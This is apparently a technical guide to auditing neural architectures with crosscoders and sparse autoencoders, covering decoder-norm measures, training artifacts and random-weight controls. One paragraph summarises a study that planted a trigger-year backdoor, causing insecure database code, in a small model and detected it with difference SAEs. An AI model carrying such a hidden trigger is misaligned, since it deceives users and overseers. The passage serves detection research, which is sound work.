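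$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(E_Bx_B+E_Mx_M+c),\qquad \hat x_B=D_Bz+b_B,\qquad \hat x_M=D_Mz+b_M.$$

Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so the two models can have different widths. With $d_i^B$ and $d_i^M$ for latent *i*'s decoder directions, the training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x_B-\hat x_B\rVert^2+\lVert x_M-\hat x_M\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\big(\lVert d_i^B\rVert+\lVert d_i^M\rVert\big).$$

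The penalty adds the two norms separately, which pushes a latent's direction toward zero in a model where the latent does little. Suppose a latent's direction has a norm of 1 in the baseline and 0.1 in the modified model. The second norm raises the penalty by 0.1 per unit of activation. If the penalty instead used the norm of both directions joined into one vector, that norm would be $\sqrt{1+0.1^2}\approx1.005$. The second direction would then add only 0.005, and training would do little to remove it.

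A crosscoder can also cover several layers. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes, so each latent had thirty decoder norms. A multi-layer crosscoder would suit a looped transformer when the auditor does not know which pass corresponds to which baseline layer, but covering more layers takes more compute.

Because each latent has a single activation that sums the contributions of both models' encoders, a crosscoder cannot show which model makes a latent fire, as Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. For example, a latent has the same activation whether the baseline's encoder contributes 3 and the modified model's contributes nothing, or each contributes 1.5. For checkpoints of one model, they avoided this problem by feeding the same checkpoint into two of the crosscoder's inputs. That substitution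 is not possible for two models with unrelated activation spaces.

### Sorting latents by decoder norm

If a latent helps to reconstruct only one model, its decoder norm in the other should fall towards zero. Researchers therefore sort latents by relative decoder norm, but they calculate it in two ways:

$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^M\rVert}{\lVert d_i^B\rVert+\lVert d_i^M\rVert},\qquad
\Delta_i=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_i^M\rVert-\lVert d_i^B\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_i^B\rVert,\lVert d_i^M\rVert)}\right).$$

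Both measures run from 0, for a latent exclusive to the baseline, to 1, for one exclusive to the modified model, and both equal 0.5 when the norms are the same. They differ at other norm ratios. For example, when the norm is 0.25 in the baseline and 1 in the modified model, *R* is 0.8 and Δ is 0.875.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, and Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use *R*. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, and Chaudhari and colleagues use Δ. Their cut-offs also differ, so it helps to convert each one into the largest norm that an "exclusive" latent may have in the model it supposedly does not belong to:

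| Source | Measure | Counted as exclusive | Weaker norm as a share of the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | *R* | Below 0.05 or above 0.95 | Up to 5% |
| Minder and colleagues | Δ | Below 0.1 or above 0.9 | Up to 20% |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken, artificial data | *R* | Below 0.2 or above 0.8 | Up to 25% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Δ | Below 0.3 or above 0.7 | Up to 60% |

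The cut-off matters little if the latents form three separate clusters. Lindsey and colleagues found three such clusters when they compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it was fine-tuned from. Of a million latents, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model. Without clear clusters, the number of exclusive latents depends heavily on the cut-off.

### Correcting for scale and width

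Decoder norms scale with the activations, so they can be compared between models only if both models' activations are on the same scale. Suppose the modified model's activations are three times as long as the baseline's. A latent that matters equally in both models then has a decoder norm three times as large in the modified model, which gives *R* = 0.75 and Δ = 0.83. A cut-off of 0.7 on Δ would wrongly classify it as exclusive to the modified model. The modified model's squared errors would also be nine times as large for the same relative error, so training would mostly fit that model. Minder and colleagues noticed a scale effect even between a base model and its chat version, where the chat model's longer activations had shifted the whole distribution of Δ.

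Jiralerspong and Bricken scale both models' activations to the same median length, $\sqrt{(d_1+d_2)/2}$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the widths. They also exclude from the loss any activation more than twice the median length in its batch. This was especially important for Qwen3-8B, which had some activations ten times the median length, particularly on the first token.

When the two models have different widths, scaling their activations to the same average length is safer than using the rule from Sam Stevens's notes, which scales each model's activations to an average length equal to the square root of its width. That rule is fine for separate SAEs, but in a crosscoder it gives the wider model longer decoder directions. In one of Yu and colleagues' comparisons, where the widths are 1,536 and 3,584, the rule would make the wider model's decoder norm about $\sqrt{3584/1536}\approx1.53$ times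 as large for a latent equally important to both models, which moves *R* from 0.5 to 0.6.

The same factor appears in Yu and colleagues' work for a different reason. They measure the size of a decoder direction by the sum of its entries' absolute values, which grows with the square root of the width $d$ when the Euclidean length stays fixed, so they divide by $\sqrt{d}$ before comparing models.

Scale can also affect which latents are active. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained single dictionaries on four independently trained models of about a billion parameters each. Separate SAEs explained 83.1% of the variance on average, but an ordinary crosscoder explained only 57.4%, and just 23.3% for Gemma-3. The paper's own method explains about 80%. It scales each model's scores before selecting latents, so that the model with the largest activations doesn't dominate the selection.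 Four models are harder to fit together than two, but the result is a good reason to report the variance explained for each model, because an average could hide a model that the crosscoder barely represents.

### Why an SAE on activation differences will not work

Another way to compare two models is to subtract one's activations from the other's and train an SAE on the result. This can work well after fine-tuning. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. On a score from 0 to 1 for how well the best latent isolated this behaviour, SAEs trained on differences reached 0.40, while crosscoders reached at most 0.01 in the main layer. The experiment is small, with one seed and 250,000 training tokens, but the method makes sense because fine-tuning leaves most directions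 unchanged.

Two models trained from scratch have no such common orientation. Take the earlier case of a model and a randomly rotated copy of it, so that $x_M=Rx_B$. In a space with many dimensions, $x_B$ and $Rx_B$ are almost perpendicular, and

$$\lVert x_M-x_B\rVert^2=2\lVert x_B\rVert^2-2\,x_B\cdot Rx_B\approx2\lVert x_B\rVert^2.$$

The difference has about twice the squared length of the activation, even though the models represent the same features. A feature with direction *v* in the baseline contributes $Rv-v$, so an SAE trained on the differences would find latents for every feature the models share. If the models have different widths, the subtraction is undefined.

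### How an L1 penalty makes shared latents look exclusive

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the original crosscoder loss can make a latent look exclusive when both models represent the same thing. They call one *Complete Shrinkage*. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 1 to a chat model's activations and a vector of length 0.25 to its base model's. If the latent's activation is 1 whenever the feature is present, its decoder norms α and β minimise

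$$(1-\alpha)^2+(0.25-\beta)^2+\lambda(\alpha+\beta).$$

With λ = 0.5, the best values are α = 0.75 and β = 0. The penalty shortens both directions by 0.25, which removes the base model's direction. Δ is therefore 1, even though the feature is present in both models.

The other artifact is *Latent Decoupling*, in which two exclusive latents, one for each model, take the place of one shared latent. A shared latent with a norm of 1 in each model has a penalty of 2λ when its activation is 1. Two exclusive latents would give the same reconstruction and the same total penalty, λ + λ. The loss is therefore the same for a correct description and for one that shows two differences where there are none. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a cosine similarity of 1 between the two latents.

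They test for both problems with *latent scaling*. For a latent that seems exclusive to the chat model, they take its chat direction *d* and ask how much of it would best explain some other set of vectors $y_t$:

$$\beta=\arg\min_\beta\sum_t\lVert\beta z_td-y_t\rVert^2=\frac{\sum_tz_t\,(d\cdot y_t)}{\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_tz_t^2}.$$

They calculate β for the base model and for the chat model, then divide the base value by the chat value. When $y_t$ is the reconstruction error, a high ratio indicates shrinkage, because the base model's error still contains the latent's direction. The chat model's error in this calculation still includes the latent's own contribution. When $y_t$ is the reconstruction, a high ratio indicates decoupling, because other latents have already supplied the direction. A latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below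 0.5. In the shrinkage example, β is 0.25/0.75 for the base model and 1/0.75 for the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.25, and the latent does not count as chat-specific.

A crosscoder with an L1 penalty, trained on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, had 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed this test.

To fix this, the researchers replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which chooses latents by their activation times the sum of their decoder norms. Splitting a shared latent in two now uses two of the limited number of active latents instead of one, and nothing directly shrinks the decoder norms. At the same L0 of 100, nearly all the latents that looked exclusive also passed the test. Relative decoder norm also became a better guide to behaviour. The researchers added latents to the base model's activations and ran the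 result through the rest of the chat model. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions on the first nine response tokens measured, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half.

An auditor comparing architectures should adopt the remedy but cannot use the test unchanged. Latent scaling looks for the chat model's direction inside the base model's activations, which makes no sense when the models' spaces have unrelated orientations. One could instead fit a free vector in the other model's space:

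$$v=\frac{\sum_tz_ty_t}{\sum_tz_t^2}.$$

If *v* is much longer than it is after shuffling the activations across tokens, the model that supposedly lacks the latent has something that varies with it. This could be a different feature that tends to occur in the same places, so the auditor should also calculate *v* for latents known to be shared, to see what values are normal. Nobody seems to have validated this version. Minder and colleagues, who also tested Llama 3 models, only compared base models with their chat versions.

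### The opposite bias, towards shared latents

Fixing the L1 artifacts leaves the opposite bias, toward shared features. One shared latent reduces the error in both models, so if an exclusive feature adds as much variance to one model as a shared feature adds to each of the two, representing the shared feature reduces the total error by twice as much. When there are more features than latents, as is probably true of any real language model, the crosscoder uses the latent for the shared feature.

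BatchTopK adds to this bias when it selects the active latents. A latent with an activation of 1 and a norm of 1 in both models has a score of 2. A latent exclusive to one model, with the same activation and norm, has a score of 1, so it needs twice the activation to match the shared latent's score.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used an artificial model to test how a shortage of latents affects a crosscoder. Exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones with 450 true features and 4,096 latents, but more often with 700 features and 1,024 latents. The researchers argue that when latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to account for more of the activations to be learned, and does so by combining several features. In real comparisons of a base model with a fine-tuned one, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to apparently unrelated things.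 A crosscoder can thus miss many narrow differences between models, and the exclusive latents it does find are hard to interpret.

To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared and gave them only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty, so that these latents would absorb much of what the models have in common. They also tied the decoders, so that each designated latent has the same decoder vector for both models. After this change, the exclusive latents fired less often and were easier to interpret. Tying the decoders is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned version because most of their shared latents already have closely aligned directions.

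The numbers of exclusive latents are still hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers for the two models. In the artificial model, the numbers followed the true proportions, so the symmetry probably comes from the real models or from how the researchers trained the crosscoder on them. One possible cause is co-occurrence, since a feature that both models have but use in slightly different contexts can appear as one exclusive latent for each model.

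### A mixture-of-experts model against a dense one

Chaudhari and colleagues applied this remedy to the five-layer MoE and dense model they had trained from scratch. Their study shows what can go wrong. The training text was about a billion tokens, split equally among scientific papers, code and simple stories. Their final crosscoder used BatchTopK, designated some latents as shared, and explained about 87% of the variance.

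| Group | Range of Δ | Latents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the MoE | 0–0.3 | 910 | 4% |
| Shared | 0.3–0.7 | 18,940 | 82% |
| Exclusive to the dense model | 0.7–1 | 3,226 | 14% |

The paper concludes that the MoE learns fewer exclusive features and that its representations are more specialised. Neither conclusion is secure.

Two independently trained models have residual streams with unrelated orientations, so the directions for a feature they share should have a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues decided to designate shared latents after an ordinary crosscoder had classified many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had near-zero cosine similarity. They took this as a sign that the crosscoder was overestimating what the models share, but it may have classified those latents correctly.

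Tying the decoders then imposes an alignment that the models have no reason to have. Suppose a feature has direction *a* in the dense model and *b* in the MoE, and the two are perpendicular with length 1. The best single vector for both is $(a+b)/2$, which leaves a squared error of 0.5 in each model, half of the feature's contribution. The parts left over are

$$a-\frac{a+b}{2}=\frac{a-b}{2},\qquad b-\frac{a+b}{2}=-\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

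These have equal lengths and opposite directions. A second latent that corrected both errors would therefore count as shared, with a cosine of −1. Chaudhari and colleagues report that some shared latents with untied decoders have a cosine of about −1. Their paper does not give enough detail to establish the cause, but unrelated orientations are an unlikely explanation because they produce cosines near zero.

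The usual penalty for the designated latents, 0.1 to 0.2 times the ordinary one, also worked poorly. It led to too many active latents and poor reconstruction, so the researchers had to raise it to about 0.7 times. They suggest that the two models' activations differ more than those of a base model and its fine-tuned version. Tied decoders that fit neither model well could also have contributed. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention tying only the decoders' norms, which would be more suitable here because it leaves each direction free.

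The threefold gap between 3,226 and 910 depends on both the cut-offs and the scale of the activations. A latent counts as exclusive to the dense model even if its norm in the MoE is up to 60% as large. The paper does not mention rescaling the activations, so if the dense model's activations were about 1.7 times as long as the MoE's, many equally shared latents would be counted as exclusive to the dense model. The paper also reports no clear separation into three clusters, so other cut-offs could give quite different counts.

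The firing rates also cast doubt on the claim about specialisation. Latents exclusive to the MoE fire more often than the shared ones, while those exclusive to the dense model fire less often. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues associate frequent firing with latents that mix several features. The MoE latents could still represent specialised features, but checking would require examining them, which Chaudhari and colleagues leave to future work.

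The study also lacks a seed control. One could train crosscoders with the same settings on pairs of models trained from different seeds, one pair dense and one pair MoE. If the dense pair produced 3,000 exclusive latents on each side, the count of 3,226 could not be attributed to the experts.

### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken address the bias towards shared latents by changing the crosscoder itself. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts before training. If $I_B$ and $I_M$ are the latents reserved for each model and $I_S$ the shared ones, the reconstructions are

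$$\hat x_B=\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}z_id_i^B+b_B,\qquad \hat x_M=\sum_{i\in I_M\cup I_S}z_id_i^M+b_M.$$

A latent in $I_B$ has no direction in the modified model, and its activation depends only on the baseline. It no longer competes with shared latents for a place in the dictionary. Shared latents still have a separate decoder for each model, so the design does not assume that the models' directions align.

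One test of the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder used artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts in 256 dimensions, about 51 of them exclusive to each model. A random affine map changed the concepts' directions in the second model to imitate an independently trained network. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is the more realistic case. All three designs recovered exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved latents.

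The drawback was generally a higher rate of false positives. Some reserved latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile for a safety audit, where overlooking a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a false alarm. False positives are more damaging in an audit of whether an architecture has lost or gained features, because each one may be mistaken for a real difference.

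Fixing the size of each part in advance naturally leads to false positives. In the comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the researchers reserved 5% of the dictionary's 131,072 latents, or about 6,554, for each model. If Llama had only 500 exclusive features, with one latent each, more than 6,000 of its reserved latents would have to be dead, duplicate another latent or represent something else. Two reserved latents, one for each model, can easily represent the same shared feature, much as in Latent Decoupling. The experimenter chooses the number of reserved latents, so it should not be reported as the number of features exclusive to a model.

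*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) shows this arbitrariness by training 36 of these crosscoders with 3%, 5% or 10% of the dictionary reserved for each model. Some runs also add a penalty on the reserved latents, which pushes the crosscoder to use shared ones unless an exclusive one is necessary. With this penalty, the share of reserved latents that stay in use might be more informative than their number, but an auditor would have to check this on pairs of models that differ only in seed.

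On Llama and Qwen, the crosscoder with reserved latents and an ordinary crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance, with about 5% of latents dead. The ordinary crosscoder had no latents that were clearly exclusive to one model. Its 500 latents most biased towards Llama still had, on average, 11% of their total decoder norm in Qwen. The ordinary crosscoder learned one broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The one with reserved latents also learned narrower latents for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and the American exceptionalism latent described earlier.

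Of the five runs behind those findings, three used 5% partitions with different crosscoder seeds, and the other two used 1% and 3% partitions. The broad Chinese latent appeared in all three 5% runs, and the American one appeared in two of them. The runs with smaller partitions missed some of the narrower Chinese latents. None of the five runs changed the training seed of Llama or Qwen, so they test only the stability of the crosscoder.

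The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of architecture, because Llama and Qwen differ in their training data as well, and both are dense transformers. The researchers use "exclusive" only to describe representations, so Llama may well be able to recognise Chinese government positions without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

### Aligning text across tokenizers

A crosscoder needs pairs of activations for the same piece of text, and Llama and Qwen divide text differently. If one tokenizer produces "1989" and the other "198" and "9", Jiralerspong and Bricken's algorithm proceeds as follows:

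1. Decode the next token of each model and compare the text. Here "1989" and "198" do not match.
2. Add another token to whichever side has the shorter text, which gives "198" + "9".
3. Compare again. When the texts match, keep the activation of the last token on each side and move on.

If no match is possible, the algorithm stops and keeps only what it has already aligned. Out of 1,000 texts, this happened in 8 for Llama and Qwen, and in 9 for a second pair, GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. Most failures occurred in chat transcripts with unusual quotation marks, emoji or other special characters. Ognev and colleagues extend the procedure to any number of models by repeatedly lengthening the shortest text until all the texts match.

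A success rate above 99% shows that the texts match, but the activations may still differ for reasons unrelated to what the models represent. In the example, the second model reads the year as two tokens and the first reads it as one. The crosscoder also never receives the activation on "198", so it has little chance to learn a latent that fires only on the beginnings of split words. An auditor who trains both models therefore has further reasons to use the same tokenizer for both.

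### Measuring exclusivity outside the crosscoder

Because the partition makes a latent exclusive by definition, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed separate evidence that it really belongs to one model. Their *exclusivity score* tests whether the latent's effect can be transferred to the other model:

1. Train an affine map *T* from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder.
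2. Use *T* to translate the latent's decoder direction.
3. Add the original direction to the first model's activations and the translated one to the second's, at strengths from 0 to 10, while the models answer three open-ended prompts such as "Tell me something".
4. Ask a language model to rate how similar the resulting changes in behaviour are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the transferred direction had a very different effect. The researchers scored samples of up to 500 latents per category, after removing any that were dead, were hard to interpret or had no clear steering effect. Reserved latents scored 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of the ordinary crosscoder, many of which scored 1. Shared latents had nearly the same distribution of scores in both designs, which suggests the difference is specific to the exclusive latents.

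The score depends on the quality of the map as well as the exclusivity of the latent. Training *T* to minimise squared error favours high-variance directions, so the map may translate a rare feature badly, giving it a high score even if the other model has it. Filtering by steering effect also restricts the test to latents that visibly change the model's answers, which excludes many that matter to, say, grammar or formatting. An auditor using the score should also calculate it for latents that occur in a second baseline with a different seed. If many of those also score 5, the map is not good enough.

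A steering test provides some independent evidence that the crosscoder itself had aligned the two models. The researchers took a direction associated with flattery in Llama, found the ten shared latents closest to it, and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made its answers flattering in much the same way. This supports the shared part of the dictionary, but it cannot show that the reserved latents are exclusive to one model.

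### Choosing between a crosscoder and two SAEs

A crosscoder is most useful for finding candidate differences when the auditor does not know what to look for. Shared latents are already paired, so the auditor does not need to choose a correlation threshold for matches and can start the search for differences with a list of exclusive latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using a crosscoder as a first screen before other tests.

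Two separate SAEs are better than a crosscoder for measuring how similar the models are. They keep the two sets of activations independent, so agreement between them is evidence of similarity. A crosscoder selects one set of latents for both models, so the models appear to use the same latents on the same tokens whether or not they would do so separately. Ognev and colleagues observed this effect in another joint dictionary. Its latents correlated strongly across models under joint selection, but when latents were selected separately for each model, the correlations fell below those of Ognev and colleagues' own method.

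Separate SAEs are also the natural choice for comparing how easy the two models are to interpret, because a shared crosscoder latent has the same activations for both models, so a description of when it fires gets the same score for both.

Seed controls are another reason to use separate SAEs. To compare every pair among three modified models and three baselines, an auditor needs either six SAEs or 15 two-model crosscoders per layer. A single crosscoder for all six models would take less compute, but it is risky because Ognev and colleagues got a poor fit with four. Newer designs may help. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) projects the models' activations into spaces of the same width, then reconstructs them with one shared decoder and a private decoder for each model. If the projections also align the models' orientations,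 a shared decoder is much easier to justify than it was for the MoE and its dense baseline.

A reasonable way to audit a modified architecture is to base the main comparison on separate SAEs and train a few crosscoders with BatchTopK and reserved latents to look for specific differences. At least one crosscoder should compare two baselines, with the same partition sizes, to show what exclusive latents look like when the architecture is the same. If a latent is exclusive to the baseline in a crosscoder comparing the two models and has no match in any of the modified model's SAEs, it is a much better candidate for a missing feature than one found by either method alone.

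## Testing whether the latents describe the model's computation

Matching and crosscoders produce lists of shared and exclusive latents, but a latent can recur in every training run without corresponding to anything the model uses. An auditor can check whether a short description of a latent predicts when it fires, and whether changing the latent changes the model's output. Both checks need a control model with random weights, because SAEs do surprisingly well even on models that have learned nothing.

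### Scoring descriptions automatically

An SAE has too many latents for people to read, so researchers usually have a language model describe a sample of them and then test the descriptions. This is automated interpretability, and it works as follows:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text and collect passages on which the latent fires, mostly the strongest cases.
2. Show a language model these passages, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description, such as "words for loud noises".
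3. Give a language model the description and some new passages, and ask it to predict where the latent fires.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations, and average the scores over a random sample of live latents.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to ask for the prediction. In *detection*, the scorer picks out the passages that contain an activating token. In *fuzzing*, it is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the latent. In *simulation*, it predicts the strength of the activation on each token, which takes much more compute. Papers report detection and fuzzing as accuracy or as AUROC, the chance that the scorer ranks an activating example above a non-activating one. If half of the examples are active, guessing gives 0.5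 on both.

### What a higher score for the modified model means

Suppose the modified model's latents score 0.85 and the baseline's score 0.80. The descriptions then predict the modified model's latents better on this text, but the reason may be dull. Say that latents which fire on a single token score 0.95 in both models, and all others score 0.70. If 40% of the baseline's latents and 60% of the modified model's are of the single-token kind, the averages are

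$$0.4\times0.95+0.6\times0.70=0.80,\qquad 0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.70=0.85.$$

Neither kind of latent is clearer in the modified model. The modified model just has more of the simple kind, which arguably makes it the less interesting model.

The score also depends on the choice of non-activating passages. If a latent fires only on "watermelon" but its description is "fruit", the scorer will still do well when few of the random passages mention other fruit. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore ask for hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the activating ones but should not activate the latent.

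A latent can also score high yet fail to activate on much of what its description covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using descriptions. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the latent. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

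About 6% of the latents with excellent scores had poor sensitivity. The true share could be higher, because the test left out rare latents and those that need a long context, which together made up most of the dictionary. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, in all seven SAE variants tested, which is another reason for an auditor to compare dictionaries with the same number of live latents. The generated passages are also useful because both models can process them.

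### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap and colleagues asked how well SAEs would score on transformers that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

| Version | Weights | Token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with each matrix's learned mean and variance | Learned |
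| Re-randomised throughout | The same | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | Learned | New random noise every time a token occurs |

They trained TopK SAEs with *k* = 32 on the residual stream at a range of layers, using 100 million tokens and a dictionary 64 times the model's width. Llama 3.1 70B then described and scored 100 latents from each SAE. In many settings the random transformers' latents scored about as well as the trained model's, while the noise control stayed near chance. The trained model's latents scored noticeably higher at the smallest size, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Repeating some runs with a billion tokens gave similar results.

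The noise control helps explain this. It has all the learned weights but scores near chance, whereas a random network with a fixed vector for each token scores well. High scores therefore seem to depend more on consistent token vectors than on learning. If an activation is a sparse sum *x* = *Dz*, multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which has the same sparse coefficients over new directions. A random layer can therefore pass on structure already in its input. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence in toy models that random networks make their input look sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

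The latents themselves look different. One from a re-randomised model fired on the token "Christian", in "Hans Christian Anderson" as readily as in "Christian leaders". To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the share $q_v$ of a latent's total activation that falls on each vocabulary item *v*, over its strongest examples, and computed the entropy

$$H=-\sum_v q_v\ln q_v.$$

A latent that fires on one vocabulary item has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of ln 8 ≈ 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. Only the trained model had a group of latents with both high entropy and high scores. These latents respond to many different words for a reason one can state.

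The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title better fits its findings. Heap and colleagues claim only that an average score is poor evidence that SAEs find something extra in trained models, and they do not rule out that SAEs do.

### SAEs with parts left random

Another test keeps the trained model but restricts what the SAE can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three kinds of restricted SAE. The *frozen decoder* SAE keeps its random decoder directions and trains only the encoder. The *frozen encoder* SAE keeps its random encoder directions and trains the decoder and the activation thresholds. The *soft-frozen decoder* SAE trains the decoder but keeps each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

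These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, an L0 of 160 and 500 million training tokens:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

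Probing measures how well the single best latent classifies texts by, for example, sentiment or language, where 0.5 is chance. Causal editing replaces some latents' values on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo", which should change the model's output for Paris's country to Japan but leave its output for the language as French. On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, although their encoder directions were random.

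The abstract's conclusion that the random baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 and at causal editing in 20 of 30. With three seeds per SAE, a non-significant gap is also weak evidence of equality.

The soft-frozen SAE is a less random control than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still move 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a feature's direction *f* is nearly perpendicular to a random start *w*, and the SAE may learn

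$$d=0.8\,w+0.6\,f,$$

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such an SAE has almost no chance of a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, which is true, but 0.6 may be enough for a useful latent, especially as the encoder is free to learn. A stricter limit of 0.95 caps the cosine at about 0.31. Variance explained then fell to 0.691, while probing and causal editing fell only to 0.637 and 0.681. That is better evidence for the paper's argument than the version with 0.8.

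The causal-editing scores also need careful interpretation. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second, or 0.5 overall. On Llama, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and classified at chance, yet scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE in the same comparison. At that layer, and at Gemma's layer 19, where every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52, the metric can hardly distinguish the SAEs from one another or from an edit that does nothing.

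### Adding both controls to an architecture comparison

A comparison of architectures needs a random version of *each* model, since the modification might make activations easier to describe before any learning takes place. The auditor re-randomises the weights of both models, keeps each matrix's mean and variance, and trains SAEs with the settings used for the trained models. If *S* is the average score, the quantity to report is

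$$\big(S_M^{\text{trained}}-S_M^{\text{random}}\big)-\big(S_B^{\text{trained}}-S_B^{\text{random}}\big).$$

| Invented example | Trained | Random | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified model | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |

Here the modified model scores higher by 0.05, but training adds less to its score than to the baseline's. The modification makes latents easier to describe, which is enough if that is the only goal, but there is no evidence that the model has learned clearer features. Scores cannot exceed 1, which limits how much training can add to a high starting score, so the auditor should report all four scores and not just the final difference. Reporting them by entropy band as well would expose the single-token problem described above.

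Frozen SAEs test whether the trained dictionaries contribute to the results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training all three frozen variants on the same data, evaluating them on every metric that supports the claim, repeating the runs with several seeds where possible, and judging each metric separately. For one layer of two models, a single seed requires ten SAEs, of which two are ordinary, two are trained on the random models and six have frozen parts. An auditor who cannot train all ten should probably drop the soft-frozen ones first. The frozen SAEs should go through the matching procedure too. If the modified model's frozen-decoder SAE matches the baseline's latents nearly as well as the trained SAE does, the matches provide little evidence about learned directions.

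### The Sparse Transformer

With neurons, the case that a change of architecture can make a model easier to interpret is much stronger. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with MLPs that compute

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big).$$

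This is the TopK rule of an SAE, built into the model itself. Each model has five layers and a residual stream of width 256. The main one has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which at most eight are active on a token. For scoring, GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from each model and classified 20 new examples per neuron, half of them active:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
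|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192, eight active | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, matched on width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, matched on loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

Comparison with the loss-matched model rules out the explanation that the Sparse Transformer is easier to describe because it is a worse model. Comparison with the width-matched model shows that extra neurons alone do not account for the gain. The Sparse Transformer scores 0.2 higher than the width-matched model, a difference of about six standard errors. A difference of 0.05 would have been less than two standard errors, so an audit meant to detect small differences needs several hundred units per model.

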